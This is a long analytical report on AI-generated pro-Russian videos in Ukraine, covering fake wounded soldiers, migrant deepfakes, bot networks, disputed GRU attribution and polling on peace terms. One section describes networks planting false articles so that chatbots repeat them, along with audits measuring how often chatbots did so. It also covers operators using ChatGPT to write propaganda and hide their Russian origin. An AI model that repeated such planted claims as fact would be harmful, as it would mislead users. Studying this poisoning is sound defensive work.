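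The study establishes that someone was running thousands of accounts to simulate local opinion among Ukrainians more than a year before the July warnings, but it can't be applied directly to the 2026 videos. It covers text comments on Telegram in places where Russia controls telecommunications and has cut people off from Ukrainian media. Much of what the bots posted there praised Russian rule and repairs to the water supply, which would make little sense under a Facebook video of a fake Ukrainian soldier. About 15% of their comments attacked Zelenskyy and the Ukrainian leadership, but fewer than 2% were about peace calls and negotiations.

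### What the view counts cover

The highest figures AFP obtained for the Pokrovsk clips were more than 300,000 likes and several million views, which accounts had gathered before TikTok deleted them. GADMO attributes these totals to accounts rather than to single videos, so they may combine dozens of clips.

NewsGuard's count from August 2026 is much smaller. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels had posted deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' short summary of NewsGuard's research, *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The video of the unnamed soldier on Soldatska Pravda drew about seven times as many views on Facebook. The difference is consistent with Telegram doing less to show clips to people who don't already follow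 a channel, although two cases can't establish that.

A video can have many more views than viewers. Platforms can count a view when a clip has barely started, and one user can produce several by letting a 15-second video repeat or by seeing copies of it on different accounts. Some views also come from the accounts used for warming. korabelov.info reported figures from the Ukrainian Center for Security and Cooperation, which monitored content about mobilization in February and March 2026. The pages blocked after this monitoring had a combined audience of just over 960,000 users and more than 138 million views, or about 144 views for each member of the audience. Neither figure is a count of the people reached, because many of the views could have come from people who didn't follow the pages, and some followers will have followed several pages. The totals also include content made without AI.

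A view count doesn't show what country the viewers were in. Rezident presents itself as Ukrainian, but OpenMinds found in January 2026 that channels of this type had hardly any connection to real Ukrainian Telegram communities and were closely tied to Russian ones. AFP's report describes these channels as a "simulated Ukrainian opposition" for Russian readers. If the lawmaker deepfakes circulated in similar channels, many of the 130,000 views may have come from Russians who already believed that Ukraine should surrender.

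People who commission propaganda also have trouble judging its reach from view counts. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions, credited a false story about Zelenskyy buying his mother two apartments in Dubai with 86 million views. According to leaked files that Baker and Bengani (2026) reported on for Bloomberg in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, the agency's own assessment attributed 10 million of those views to 19 "project contractors" who had shared the story. The agency has to meet performance targets, so it has good reason to report the largest number it can.

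People can also make money from views, whether or not viewers believe the videos. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used synthetic news anchors and invented headlines to profit from interest in the war. One of its channels claimed in January that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The network's nearly two billion views far exceed any count recorded for the fake soldier videos, but they show only that people clicked, and some viewers of any fake will have been amused, suspicious or looking to debunk it.

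### Text written for chatbots

Russian networks also publish false text for AI systems to find. This text can get into a chatbot's answers if a developer includes it in a model's training data or if the chatbot finds it while searching the web. Web search is much faster, since an article published today could affect an answer tomorrow. The chatbot would usually repeat the claim without showing the video. But someone who has just watched the "Indian man" video might well ask a chatbot whether Ukraine is bringing in migrants, and the answer could draw on articles from the same campaign.

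In May 2026, the Center accused ZOV, a network of websites it links to the migration campaign, of mass-producing anti-migrant articles so that search engines and chatbots would present their claims as true. RBC-Ukraine's report on the warning gives no example of a chatbot doing so. ZOV could also be publishing so many similar articles to attract ordinary search traffic.

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites based in Moscow, is better documented. In a 2025 NewsGuard test described by the technology site The Decoder, six of ten chatbots repeated as fact a story the network had invented about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting the Pravda sites directly in March of that year, but then began using the network's posts on the Russian social network VK as sources.

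In "Project 2026", a more ambitious plan in the files Bloomberg reviewed, the Social Design Agency wanted to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would rank well in searches. According to a planning document for Germany dated January 15, 200,000 web pages had been created. The document's monthly targets were to edit 100 articles and use them to "train" six AI platforms. For Armenia, the agency proposed a copy of Wikipedia whose editors would find the most-read pages and add Russia-friendly claims to them.

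European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the 73 files were genuine, and its reporters confirmed that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. It is much less certain whether the plan worked. A web host suspended three Armenian sites of this kind on June 9, and a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation doubted that copies of Wikipedia could last without many editors. The projects Bloomberg described targeted Germany, Armenia, France and Britain, and none involved fake Ukrainian soldiers or Indian migrants. The files are therefore evidence of a method Russian operators want to use, but are only indirectly relevant to the July videos.

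Several organizations have tested how often chatbots repeat false or Russian claims, but they measured different things.

| Test | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Answers repeating false claims in the news | 35%, up from 18% a year earlier |
| ISD, October 2025 | Answers citing sources attributed to the Russian state | Almost a fifth |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Answers from 11 chatbots repeating any of 10 false claims | More than 28% |
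| GDI, October 2026 | Answers repeating contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims on little-covered topics | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, 71% for Mistral Large |

According to the Ukrainian site Mezha, NewsGuard attributed the rise in 2025 to chatbots that had begun searching the web instead of declining to answer. Individual chatbots' rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. The lower figure in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) may reflect better chatbots or different claims. Neither audit was limited to Russian propaganda.

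The ISD result also doesn't show that chatbots endorsed the Russian sources they cited. In its breakdown by topic, chatbots cited Russian sources in 28.5% of answers about conscription in Ukraine and perceptions of NATO, but in 10% or fewer of those about refugees or war crimes, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. Mobilization, a main theme of the fake soldier videos, was thus among the subjects on which chatbots cited Russian sources most often. More recently, in July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that researchers had found Google's Gemini and other models citing an outlet under EU sanctions in answers about Ukraine.

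The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its researchers deliberately asked about "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media hardly mention, so 70% is not a general error rate. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral gave eight answers, some stating that there was no evidence and others presenting the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and reported finding no independent confirmation. Across all answers on contested or false claims, Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third and Claude in about a fifth.

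This suggests that planted text works best where nobody else has written anything. The claim that Ukraine is importing millions of Indians probably won't work well now, because Ukrainian journalists have published detailed rebuttals that a chatbot can find. An invented story about a small unit or a distant village is more likely to work.

Language may also matter. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that developers may have too few specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data. ISD found that the language of a question made little difference, but the languages it tested included German, French, Spanish and Italian, which all have far more speakers than Ukrainian.

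## Who is behind the videos

A video may pass through several people who have never met before a channel shows it to a large audience. Someone makes it, perhaps to order, and others share it for their own reasons. The result may help Russia even if none of them works for it. The claim that "Russia is behind the videos" can therefore mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who usually has it |
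|---|---|---|
| Who made the clip? | Prompts, account records, project files | The AI company, or whoever has the maker's computer |
| Who ordered it? | Instructions, contracts, payments, internal reports | The people involved, intelligence services, leakers |
| Who spread it? | Login and administrator data, posting times, repeated wording | Platforms, though outsiders can see some of it |
| Whom does it serve? | The content and its likely effects | Anyone who watches it |

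Many attributions are based on who benefits from a clip, probably because judging that takes no inside knowledge. But it is weak evidence of who made or ordered the clip.

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues), a joint report by the Ukrainian government's Center for Strategic Communications and a NATO-affiliated research center, tests a framework for identifying who is behind such operations on real cases. The Center for Countering Disinformation's warnings about the videos are much briefer.

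### The accusation against the GRU

The Center was most specific about the migration campaign. According to Ukrinform's *Russia expands disinformation campaign on migration in Ukraine*, it said that networks "directly connected" to the GRU's 85th Main Special Service Center were simultaneously amplifying manipulative content. It named three other sources of support: media linked to Viktor Medvedchuk, a politician whom Ukraine accuses of treason; channels linked to Vasyl Prozorov, a propagandist under sanctions; and the ZOV network. The statement mentioned AI-generated videos on TikTok and bot farms on Facebook, but Ukrinform's report doesn't identify who made the videos or ran the bots.

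That claim is about who spread the content. Andriy Kovalenko, who headed the Center at the time, went further in UNN's *Russia is promoting the topic of migrants in Ukraine through GRU networks*. He says the 85th center is conducting the campaign through its own networks, and calls "a bunch of videos using AI" "their handiwork". "Their" could mean the GRU alone or everyone he had named.

Earlier in May the Center had been more cautious. It said the subject of labor migration "contains elements of artificial interference" and that it had recorded bot accounts spreading generated content, according to UNN's *CCD reports intensification of Russian manipulation campaign regarding labor migration in Ukraine*. Over the following weeks, the Center may have found better evidence or become more confident in the evidence it already had.

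Reports of the GRU claim include no account names, posting times or documents. Kovalenko's only figures were for work permits, which help show that the fear of migrants is exaggerated but are not evidence of who encouraged it.

The Center said its finding came from an analysis of the information sources involved. Some of that evidence should be easy to publish, since posts on public channels are not secret. A list of channels and posting times would let others check whether the channels posted simultaneously. But that would show only that they were coordinating or copying each other. Tying them to a particular GRU unit would require other evidence, such as login records, payments or leaked orders.

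Kyiv Post reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. It found both the May 9 start date and the calls for street protests in Kharkiv, a city under daily bombardment, suspicious. It then found nearly identical messages in Moldova, where posts accused President Maia Sandu's party of bringing in hostile outsiders instead of bringing Moldovans home. Pro-Russian separatist groups and media linked to Transnistria, a breakaway region under Russian military protection, amplified these posts. After that, Kyiv Post considered the source "obvious".

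The Moldovan parallel is the strongest part of this argument, because Ukraine's mobilization can't explain a panic in a country that isn't at war. But politicians across Europe have accused governments of replacing their people with foreigners, and pro-Russian media could have copied a message that was working in a neighboring country. The parallel makes Russian amplification more likely, but it isn't evidence that the GRU was involved, let alone a particular GRU unit.

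### The 85th center, the 72nd center and Sandworm

112.ua's *Kremlin Propaganda Exploits AI and Deepfakes to Stoke Panic Over Migrants* names different culprits. It summarizes a program on the Ukrainian channel Espreso, whose host, Andrii Smolii, says the Kremlin coordinates the campaign. The "structures" the article lists are the GRU's 72nd center and the hacker group Sandworm.

The 85th center, the 72nd and Sandworm are separate units. The US government identifies the 85th with the hackers known as Fancy Bear or APT28, and Sandworm with a different GRU unit. Analysts usually describe the 72nd as a psychological warfare unit, so by reputation alone it would be the more obvious suspect for a propaganda campaign. Several units could also have worked together, though neither the Center nor 112.ua says so.

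112.ua gives no evidence for its version and seems careless with facts. It says the fake video of the Chernivtsi official appeared on April 13, 2023, seven months before the date Ukrinform gives for the original footage. It may also have garbled the names of the units. The Center's designation, the 85th, is better sourced, but it still rests only on the Center's claim.

Two Ukrainian government bodies gave quite different impressions of whom Russia was trying to deceive. Andrii Yusov, a representative of Ukraine's military intelligence service, spoke at a media forum in Lviv on May 15, while anti-migrant posts were surging. Euromaidan Press' *Even the FSB knows you won't believe it* (2026) summarizes him as arguing that Russian disinformation had flipped "from flooding Ukraine to feeding Russians". About two weeks later, the Center described a large GRU campaign aimed at Ukrainians. Yusov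 may have been describing a general trend to which the migration campaign was an exception, and the outlet's summary may be blunter than his remarks.

### The wounded soldiers

In the warnings described here, the Center did not make a comparable accusation about the fake wounded soldiers. In July it blamed Russian propaganda. In its December 2025 warning about AI soldiers on TikTok, it blamed "propagandists", according to RBC-Ukraine.

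112.ua's *AI-Generated Videos of Ukrainians Are a Russian Disinformation Tactic, Counterintelligence Confirms* attributes the claim about the "peace at any cost" street interviews to the Center. "Counterintelligence" is probably a mistranslation of the Center's name, but it makes the claim look stronger than it is by suggesting that a counterintelligence agency investigated the videos.

According to the Kyiv Independent, the Center also said that the crying 23-year-old conscript's face belonged to a Russian citizen. DW's face search supports this, but knowing whose face was used doesn't establish who made the clip.

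The most direct accusation about who makes the fake soldier videos came from a Russian military blogger with Kremlin ties. In late 2025 he accused Russian state media of using AI to generate videos of Ukrainian troops surrendering and of deliberately targeting social media users. Ukrinform's *ISW rejects Russian claims that 'frontline in Ukraine will imminently collapse'* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organization that tracks the front, relayed the accusation. A pro-war Russian has less reason than a Ukrainian official to invent such a charge, but Russian war bloggers often quarrel with state media, and this one may have been guessing. He was also talking about surrender videos, months before the videos of wounded soldiers appeared.

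112.ua's summary of Smolii's program lists "deepfakes featuring veterans" among the migration campaign's fakes. If the same people made the soldier videos and the foreign worker videos, the GRU claim might apply to the soldier videos too, but the article doesn't describe any of the veteran deepfakes.

Russia is still the most plausible suspect. The videos' demand for peace on any terms suits its war aims, and Russian outlets have spread similar clips. But it matters whether the makers are intelligence officers, paid contractors or volunteers, partly because sanctions might stop a contractor but would hardly affect a volunteer. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, told the BBC that such campaigns offer Russia more "plausible deniability" than outlets like RT, in a comment reproduced in RUSI's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online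 disinformation campaigns* (2026). Deniability also makes a mistaken accusation harder to disprove, since one would expect to find no visible link to Moscow whether a Russian operation was well hidden or didn't exist.

### Videos made for money

Some producers of fake war videos probably just want viewers. DFRLab investigated a network of 26 AI-made YouTube channels in English and Russian, with nearly two million subscribers in total. One channel accounted for more than a billion of the network's 1.8 billion views, and the smallest had 13 subscribers.

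The channels published near-identical videos under similar names and logos, and eight of them stopped posting and started again at the same time. People often associate such signs with a state operation. DFRLab concluded that someone was coordinating the channels, but did not claim that a government was involved. The Center has offered less evidence of coordination for the fake soldiers on Facebook.

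DFRLab could not confirm the profit motive. It saw advertisements running on the videos, which means YouTube treated them as suitable for advertising, but it could not determine whether the channels' owners received any of the advertising revenue.

In the summer and autumn of 2025, several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan. They then switched to Ukraine, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab thought the channels seemed to be testing which subjects drew the most engagement. That would make sense for a business, but a campaign to make Ukrainians accept a bad peace would be expected to stay on Ukraine even when viewers lost interest.

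The same test would be useful for the fake soldiers. If an account that posts bandaged Ukrainians also posts crying Americans and miracle cures, its owner is probably after clicks. The Center has not published the posting histories of the July accounts, and newly created ones would have little history. Their newness is some evidence against advertising income as the motive, because platforms generally pay an account only after it has built an audience. But a spammer could plan to sell the account once it had followers.

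### Flags over villages Russia had not taken

Some AI fakes of the war come from Russian soldiers and bloggers who seem to be acting largely on their own. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes their videos of Russian soldiers raising flags in villages that Russia had not captured.

The makers start with real footage of a village, often filmed from above, and use AI to insert soldiers and a flag. Analysts normally compare a video's buildings and roads with satellite images to establish where it was filmed, but this check doesn't expose these fakes because the location is genuine. The mistakes are in the inserted soldiers and flags. In one video from Bilyi Kolodiaz in the Kharkiv region, the soldier was improbably large and suddenly vanished, and in another video a flag melted into a roof.

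The institute counted at least 35 suspected fakes from June through August 2026. Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. At least 10 regiments and brigades featured in the videos, but the institute attributed the videos to a "grassroots effort" by several bloggers and some units, and found no sign that the practice was standard across the army.

Units have a practical reason to make such videos, because a commander who has missed a deadline for taking a village can use one to persuade his superiors that he met it. The blogger Voin DV credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometers beyond the Russian front line. A Russian war blogger quoted in *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) complained that distorted reports passed up the chain of command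 give the leadership a false picture of the front.

On July 30, a source covering Russia's northern forces claimed that their commander had dismissed the head of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of its battalion commanders over the Bilyi Kolodiaz video.

In a separate case in December, the military analyst Rob Lee said that Russia had recently removed a regiment commander near Dobropillia for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of advances, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War left open whether the report was true and, if so, whether the dismissal was an isolated case.

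If commanders are losing their jobs over these fakes, Moscow presumably didn't order all of them. But the state has used some of them. The institute found suspected fakes on the Defense Ministry's channels and those of the state news agency TASS, and called the footage part of a "deliberate cognitive warfare campaign". This could still fit its description of a grassroots effort if units and bloggers make the videos and officials then find them useful. At least four suspected or confirmed fakes from Kostiantynivka appeared on July 3 and 4, around the time of a staged meeting at which Putin exaggerated Russian gains there. Someone may have ordered them for the occasion, or units may have rushed to supply footage that supported the president's claims.

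The flag videos show that people in the Russian military can make AI fakes without a central campaign. This explanation fits the wounded-soldier videos less well, because a regiment commander gains nothing from posting a fake video of a wounded Ukrainian on Facebook. If those videos were also made without a central campaign, their makers were more likely pro-Russian volunteers, though no one has yet published evidence of their involvement.

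When the Russian southern force accused Ukraine in July of faking a flag video, also in Kostiantynivka, it did not respond to the Center's claims about soldiers or migrants.

### Ukrainians who spread the story

Some of the people who spread the migration story are Ukrainians with their own reasons. An activist may believe it, a politician may want votes, and an editor may just want clicks. NGL.media's *An illusory threat* (2026) reports that members of the far right and some immigrants were organizing small street protests against labor migration in May, and that even "quite respectable politicians" had taken up anti-migrant rhetoric.

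Smolii's program divided those responsible into a technical network, committed propagandists and "useful idiots". The last label is unfair to someone who had opposed labor migration for years before seeing any fake blog. It also obscures the fact that an activist who shares a video of an "Indian migrant" believing it is real, unlike a bot operator, could be persuaded by a fact-check. Texty's study suggested that Ukrainians with large audiences did much to make the subject prominent, but that finding doesn't identify who made the videos they were reacting to.

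### What an AI company can see

AI companies have records that could identify who made a video. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X whose main channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI's investigators later found six of them on six different X accounts. To readers on X, they looked like the opinions of six different people. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI therefore concluded that the size of the account mattered more than the use of AI.

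The logs also show that the same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including a network of amplifiers, and to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The documents don't name any clients, so they don't show who, if anyone, bought these services.

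OpenAI said that at least some of the accounts "likely originated in Russia", but it could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted it. It also found no activity in Africa matching the sales pitches. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI blocks Kremlin-linked propaganda network using ChatGPT* (2026) mentions a US reward of up to $10 million for information on Rybar. It also says the users planned operations with Sora, but according to OpenAI, they used ChatGPT for planning, and a user made Sora videos to promote the Rybar brand.

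Another case in the same report came closer to showing who gave the orders. A user writing articles about African politics sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions and feedback that they attributed to a manager. Facebook's public settings listed administrators of the related pages in both Russia and Ukraine, so location data alone could have suggested either country.

In August, OpenAI reported on accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel, the International Burke Institute. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. Someone who saw only the finished comments would not have had those clues. Even with the ChatGPT logs, OpenAI couldn't work out how the operators were connected to the institute or to several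 people in Israel who seemed to represent it.

Neither the Rybar case nor the Burke Institute case, as OpenAI describes them, involved fake Ukrainian soldiers or migrants. A company also sees only what people do with its own models. If Sora generated the video of the crying conscript, OpenAI may have records of who requested it. But whoever made the July videos could have used a downloaded generator such as Wan, and then there may be no company with logs to check.

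### How far to trust the Center

The Center may know more than it publishes. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fakes about Kupiansk* (2025) describes Kovalenko as an officer in the Defense Forces. The Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 5 reported that in November 2026 the Center and Ukraine's military intelligence service jointly exposed what they called a Russian influence network in EU countries. The claim about the GRU could therefore rest on intercepted messages or a source inside Russia, and publishing that evidence might reveal the source.

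Readers can't tell when the Center has inside information, because it writes about orders and motives in the same confident tone either way. In December 2025 Kovalenko said that propagandists had been told to deny that Zelenskyy had visited Kupiansk. He might have known of an actual instruction or inferred one from many accounts making the same claim at once.

On July 14, 2022, the Center published a list of foreign and other public figures who it said promoted narratives "consonant with Russian propaganda". CNSNews counted 72 people on the list, 28 of them US citizens. The list included Senator Rand Paul, the political scientist John Mearsheimer and the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who called it "McCarthyite". The military analyst Edward Luttwak was on it for suggesting referendums in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine labels Americans for ‘Russian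 propaganda’ on blacklist*.

The Center defended the list in a letter to the British website UnHerd. Its acting head, Andrii Shapovalov, wrote that Russia had long used representatives of other countries to spread its messages, and that the list was meant mainly to protect Ukrainians from manipulation. He gave three criteria for inclusion: the people listed repeated narratives that resonated with Russian propaganda, they did so systematically over a long time, and Kremlin media actively used them (UnHerd, 2022).

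This defense is stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge. The criteria don't accuse anyone of taking orders or money from Moscow, and the Center has no power to punish people itself. Kremlin media do quote Western critics of Ukraine, and Ukrainians might reasonably want to know which ones.

But the Center's eight examples of such narratives mixed falsehoods with opinions. One was that the events in Bucha, where Russian troops killed civilians, were fake. Another was that sanctions against Russia weren't working, though UnHerd pointed out that mainstream publications such as *The Guardian* and *The Economist* were discussing the same view. Someone could reach that conclusion from trade statistics and end up on Russian television without ever having dealt with a Russian official. The Center removed the list from its website soon afterward without explanation, then published an updated one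 in October 2022.

The list was about whose interests a statement serves, but many readers took it as a list of people working for Russia. The warnings about the videos can cause the same confusion, particularly when the Center infers who made a clip from the clip's purpose. The GRU claim is different because it names a specific unit, which either amplified the posts or didn't. The 2022 dispute doesn't make that claim false, but it is a good reason to want the channel names and posting times before repeating it as fact.

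## What effect the videos have

Whether the videos worked is a separate question from whether the GRU ordered them. A clip has an effect only if someone sees it, takes something from it, changes an opinion and acts on the new opinion, and any of these steps can fail. The view counts make it fairly certain that many people saw the best-known clips, but they don't show how many of those viewers were Ukrainian. In laboratory tests, viewers often can't tell a generated clip from a real one. The evidence on whether viewers change their opinions or act differently is much weaker.

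Believing that a clip is real is different from being influenced by it. One viewer may accept that the soldier exists but think he is wrong about the war. Another may realize that he is fake and still come away a little more tired of the war or less sure what to trust. Tests of whether people can recognize a fake don't measure these changes in attitude.

### What experiments have found

*The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans, who were randomly assigned to watch a message as a video, read a transcript of it, or see no message. Compared with the transcript, the video made people more likely to believe that the events in it had really happened, but its advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller. If this also holds for the fake soldiers, showing the man on video mainly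 makes him seem real and adds less to the persuasiveness of his argument.

A fake may also do damage without convincing anyone. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the full video, which reveals that it is fake, and others saw shortened versions without the reveal. The shortened versions did not deceive significantly more people, but they left more of them unsure what to believe, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. However, viewers could consider whether someone as famous as Obama would say such a thing, which they cannot do with an invented soldier.

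Warning labels seem to help only partly. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants who read a warning and believed it still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. This result probably applies less to the soldier videos, because an argument can be just as good when a machine writes it, while a wounded man's testimony loses most of its value if he was never wounded.

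None of these studies tested how an invented soldier affects Ukrainian viewers, or whether a speaker's injury makes him more persuasive. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen viewers a video of a bandaged soldier, an unhurt soldier or a civilian reading the same script, with or without a label, and asking the viewers about peace terms a few weeks later.

### Polls on peace terms

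The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks respondents how much longer they are ready to endure the war and whether Ukraine could withdraw from the parts of Donbas it still controls in exchange for American and European security guarantees. Both questions are close to the fake soldiers' message.

The January figures below come from *A grim reality and a brighter future*, by the Warsaw research institute OSW, and Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026). The April and summer figures come from *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds* (Aris, 2026), and the later ones come from *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (Grushetskyi, 2026).

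| KIIS poll | Ready to endure "as long as necessary" | Leaving Donbas is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Nearly two-thirds | 52% |
| April 2026 | 48% | – |
| July 20–August 3, 2026 | 61% | 60% |
| October 2026 | 62–63% | 61% |
| November 21–December 2, 2026 | 55% | 61% |

The summer poll is the most relevant one, because KIIS questioned its 974 respondents within a month of the Center's two July warnings. Only 12% said that further resistance was futile, which is roughly what the fake soldiers claim, while 77% thought that Russia was advancing very slowly and at enormous cost, and that Ukraine could still resist effectively. Most respondents (60%) would have accepted a compromise that froze the current front line in exchange for security guarantees.

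Fewer people in the latest poll, which surveyed 1,026, were ready to endure as long as necessary. The undecided share grew from 11–13% to 18%, while the share willing to hold out for half a year at most rose only from 21% to 24%, which is within the margin of error. Grushetskyi, the institute's executive director, suggests the causes may be Russian attacks on civilians, political events at home and abroad, and the onset of winter with its power cuts.

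Similarly, willingness to give up land fell slightly, if it changed at all, in late 2025, when the first videos of weeping and surrendering soldiers were circulating. KIIS was then asking about territorial concessions in general. Censor.NET's *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions* reports that in early October 2025, 54% rejected any concessions and 38% were ready for some. UNN's *More than half of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia* reports 53% and 33% in a poll of 1,001 people from November 26 to December 29. The undecided share rose from 8% to 14%.

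Other polls seem to show a public much more willing to compromise. On October 1, 2026, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported that 51.7% of respondents in an Active Group poll would accept territorial compromises to end the war. According to For-UA, about 41% leaned against this or ruled it out. UNN's *Более 80% украинцев поддерживают переговоры о мире, а 56% допускают территориальные уступки* (2026) reports a Rating group poll in which 56% were open to concessions in return for Western guarantees.

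In March, KIIS recorded 61% support for a deal that combined territorial concessions with EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction, according to bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026).

The results differ partly because "territorial compromise" can mean anything from a ceasefire to handing over cities. Sociopolis' *Ставлення населення України до актуальних суспільно-політичних питань (початок червня 2026 року)* (2026) separates these possibilities. From June 1 to 9, the firm asked 1,958 people which outcome they would consider the minimum acceptable for Ukraine:

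- 35.4% chose only a full return to the 1991 borders.
- 16.4% chose the return of everything Russia had occupied since February 24, 2022.
- 27.8% chose a ceasefire at or near the current front line, without recognizing the occupied territories as Russian.
- 12.8% chose withdrawing from Donbas in exchange for guarantees, again without recognition.

Someone who chose the ceasefire could easily answer yes to Active Group's question and no to the KIIS question about Donbas. Anyone arguing that the videos are or aren't working can find a poll that seems to prove their point.

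In its latest survey, KIIS measured how much wording matters by randomly assigning each respondent one of three versions of the Donbas question. With the usual version, which doesn't specify the guarantees, 61% refused. When told that Ukraine would have to withdraw first and that American guarantees would not include troops, air cover or free weapons, 75% refused. When told that Western troops would deploy first, with a duty to repel a new Russian attack, 51% refused. Each version went to only 320–355 people, so the margin of error was 7 points, and the drop from 61% to 51% is barely large enough to be convincing.

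These respondents all answered in the same weeks of the war, so the differences in their answers should come from the wording or from chance. Differences between one month's poll and the next could also come from events in the war.

### Why a change in the polls can't be credited to the videos

Between April and early August, while videos of fake wounded soldiers were spreading on TikTok and Facebook, the share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war rose by 13 percentage points. This is weak evidence of the videos' effect on morale, as a fall of the same size would have been.

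Too much else was changing to isolate the videos' effect. Aris mentions a spring anti-conscription riot in Lviv. In July, Russian missiles were hitting Kyiv and the government changed. By October, when readiness stood at 62%, Washington had eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it gave Ukraine, according to *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* (Mukhina, 2026). Any of these events could plausibly sway more people than a 45-second clip, and their effects aren't all easy to predict. In August, RBC-Ukraine reported that after mass ballistic missile attacks, Kyiv residents still opposed territorial concessions in exchange for guarantees.

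The polls are also too small to detect a modest effect. When two polls each have a margin of error of about 4 points, the difference between them has to be nearly 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the videos had changed the minds of 2% of adults, or several hundred thousand people, the polls would probably have missed it.

Asking poll respondents whether they had seen the videos would help only a little in measuring their effect. People who already want peace on any terms may be more likely to watch such clips to the end, and TikTok may then show them more. A poll would then show more defeatism among viewers of the fakes even if the fakes had persuaded nobody.

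The KIIS polls also leave out Ukrainians who left after the invasion and residents of occupied territory. According to an analysis on Russia Matters, many who doubted Ukraine's ability to resist have emigrated, which may make the remaining public look more united. These gaps don't explain month-to-month changes very well, but they mean the polls miss some people whom the fakes might most easily persuade.

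### Attitudes to foreigners

A good poll on migration predates the spring wave. *Attitudes of Ukrainian Society toward Migration* (Dembitskyi and Burova, 2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,007 adults from December 4 to 17, 2025. Asked about people from other countries coming to live in Ukraine, 55.7% saw some or significant benefit to the country and 15.9% saw harm. Most respondents also expected immigration to increase, so the prospect alone did not seem to alarm them.

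That result weakens the argument that the fakes merely revealed already widespread hostility. But the question was about foreigners in general, and someone who welcomes them may still object to employers recruiting cheap labor during a war. In a Transparency International Ukraine survey from June and July 2025, cited by Detector Media, 31% named the arrival of labor migrants as one of the risks of European integration.

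Measuring a change would require asking the December question again, but the surveys conducted after the spring wave covered businesses instead. In July, the job site OLX Robota found that 78% of employers were short of staff, up from 60% a year earlier, but that employers were still reluctant to consider foreign workers (Komersant Ukrainian, *Will Foreigners Displace Ukrainians from the Labor Market?*, 2026). The European Business Association surveyed 100 executives and personnel specialists between May 18 and June 5. Odessa Journal reports that 58% did not consider foreign workers more economical for their companies, while 3% did. Cost and paperwork could explain this reluctance even if propaganda had no effect.

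### The May rallies

The clearest sign of action came on May 23, when opponents of labor migration rallied on Independence Square in Kyiv. Texty describes masked young men carrying far-right flags and women with placards demanding a "White Ukraine". The Kyiv rally and similar ones elsewhere drew several dozen people, but social media posts called them "mass rallies across Ukraine".

Exaggerating the size of the rallies may have mattered more than the rallies themselves. Someone undecided about migration could have ignored a few dozen far-right demonstrators, but might have taken apparent mass protests as a sign that ordinary Ukrainians were angry. Bots that comment under videos create a similar impression.

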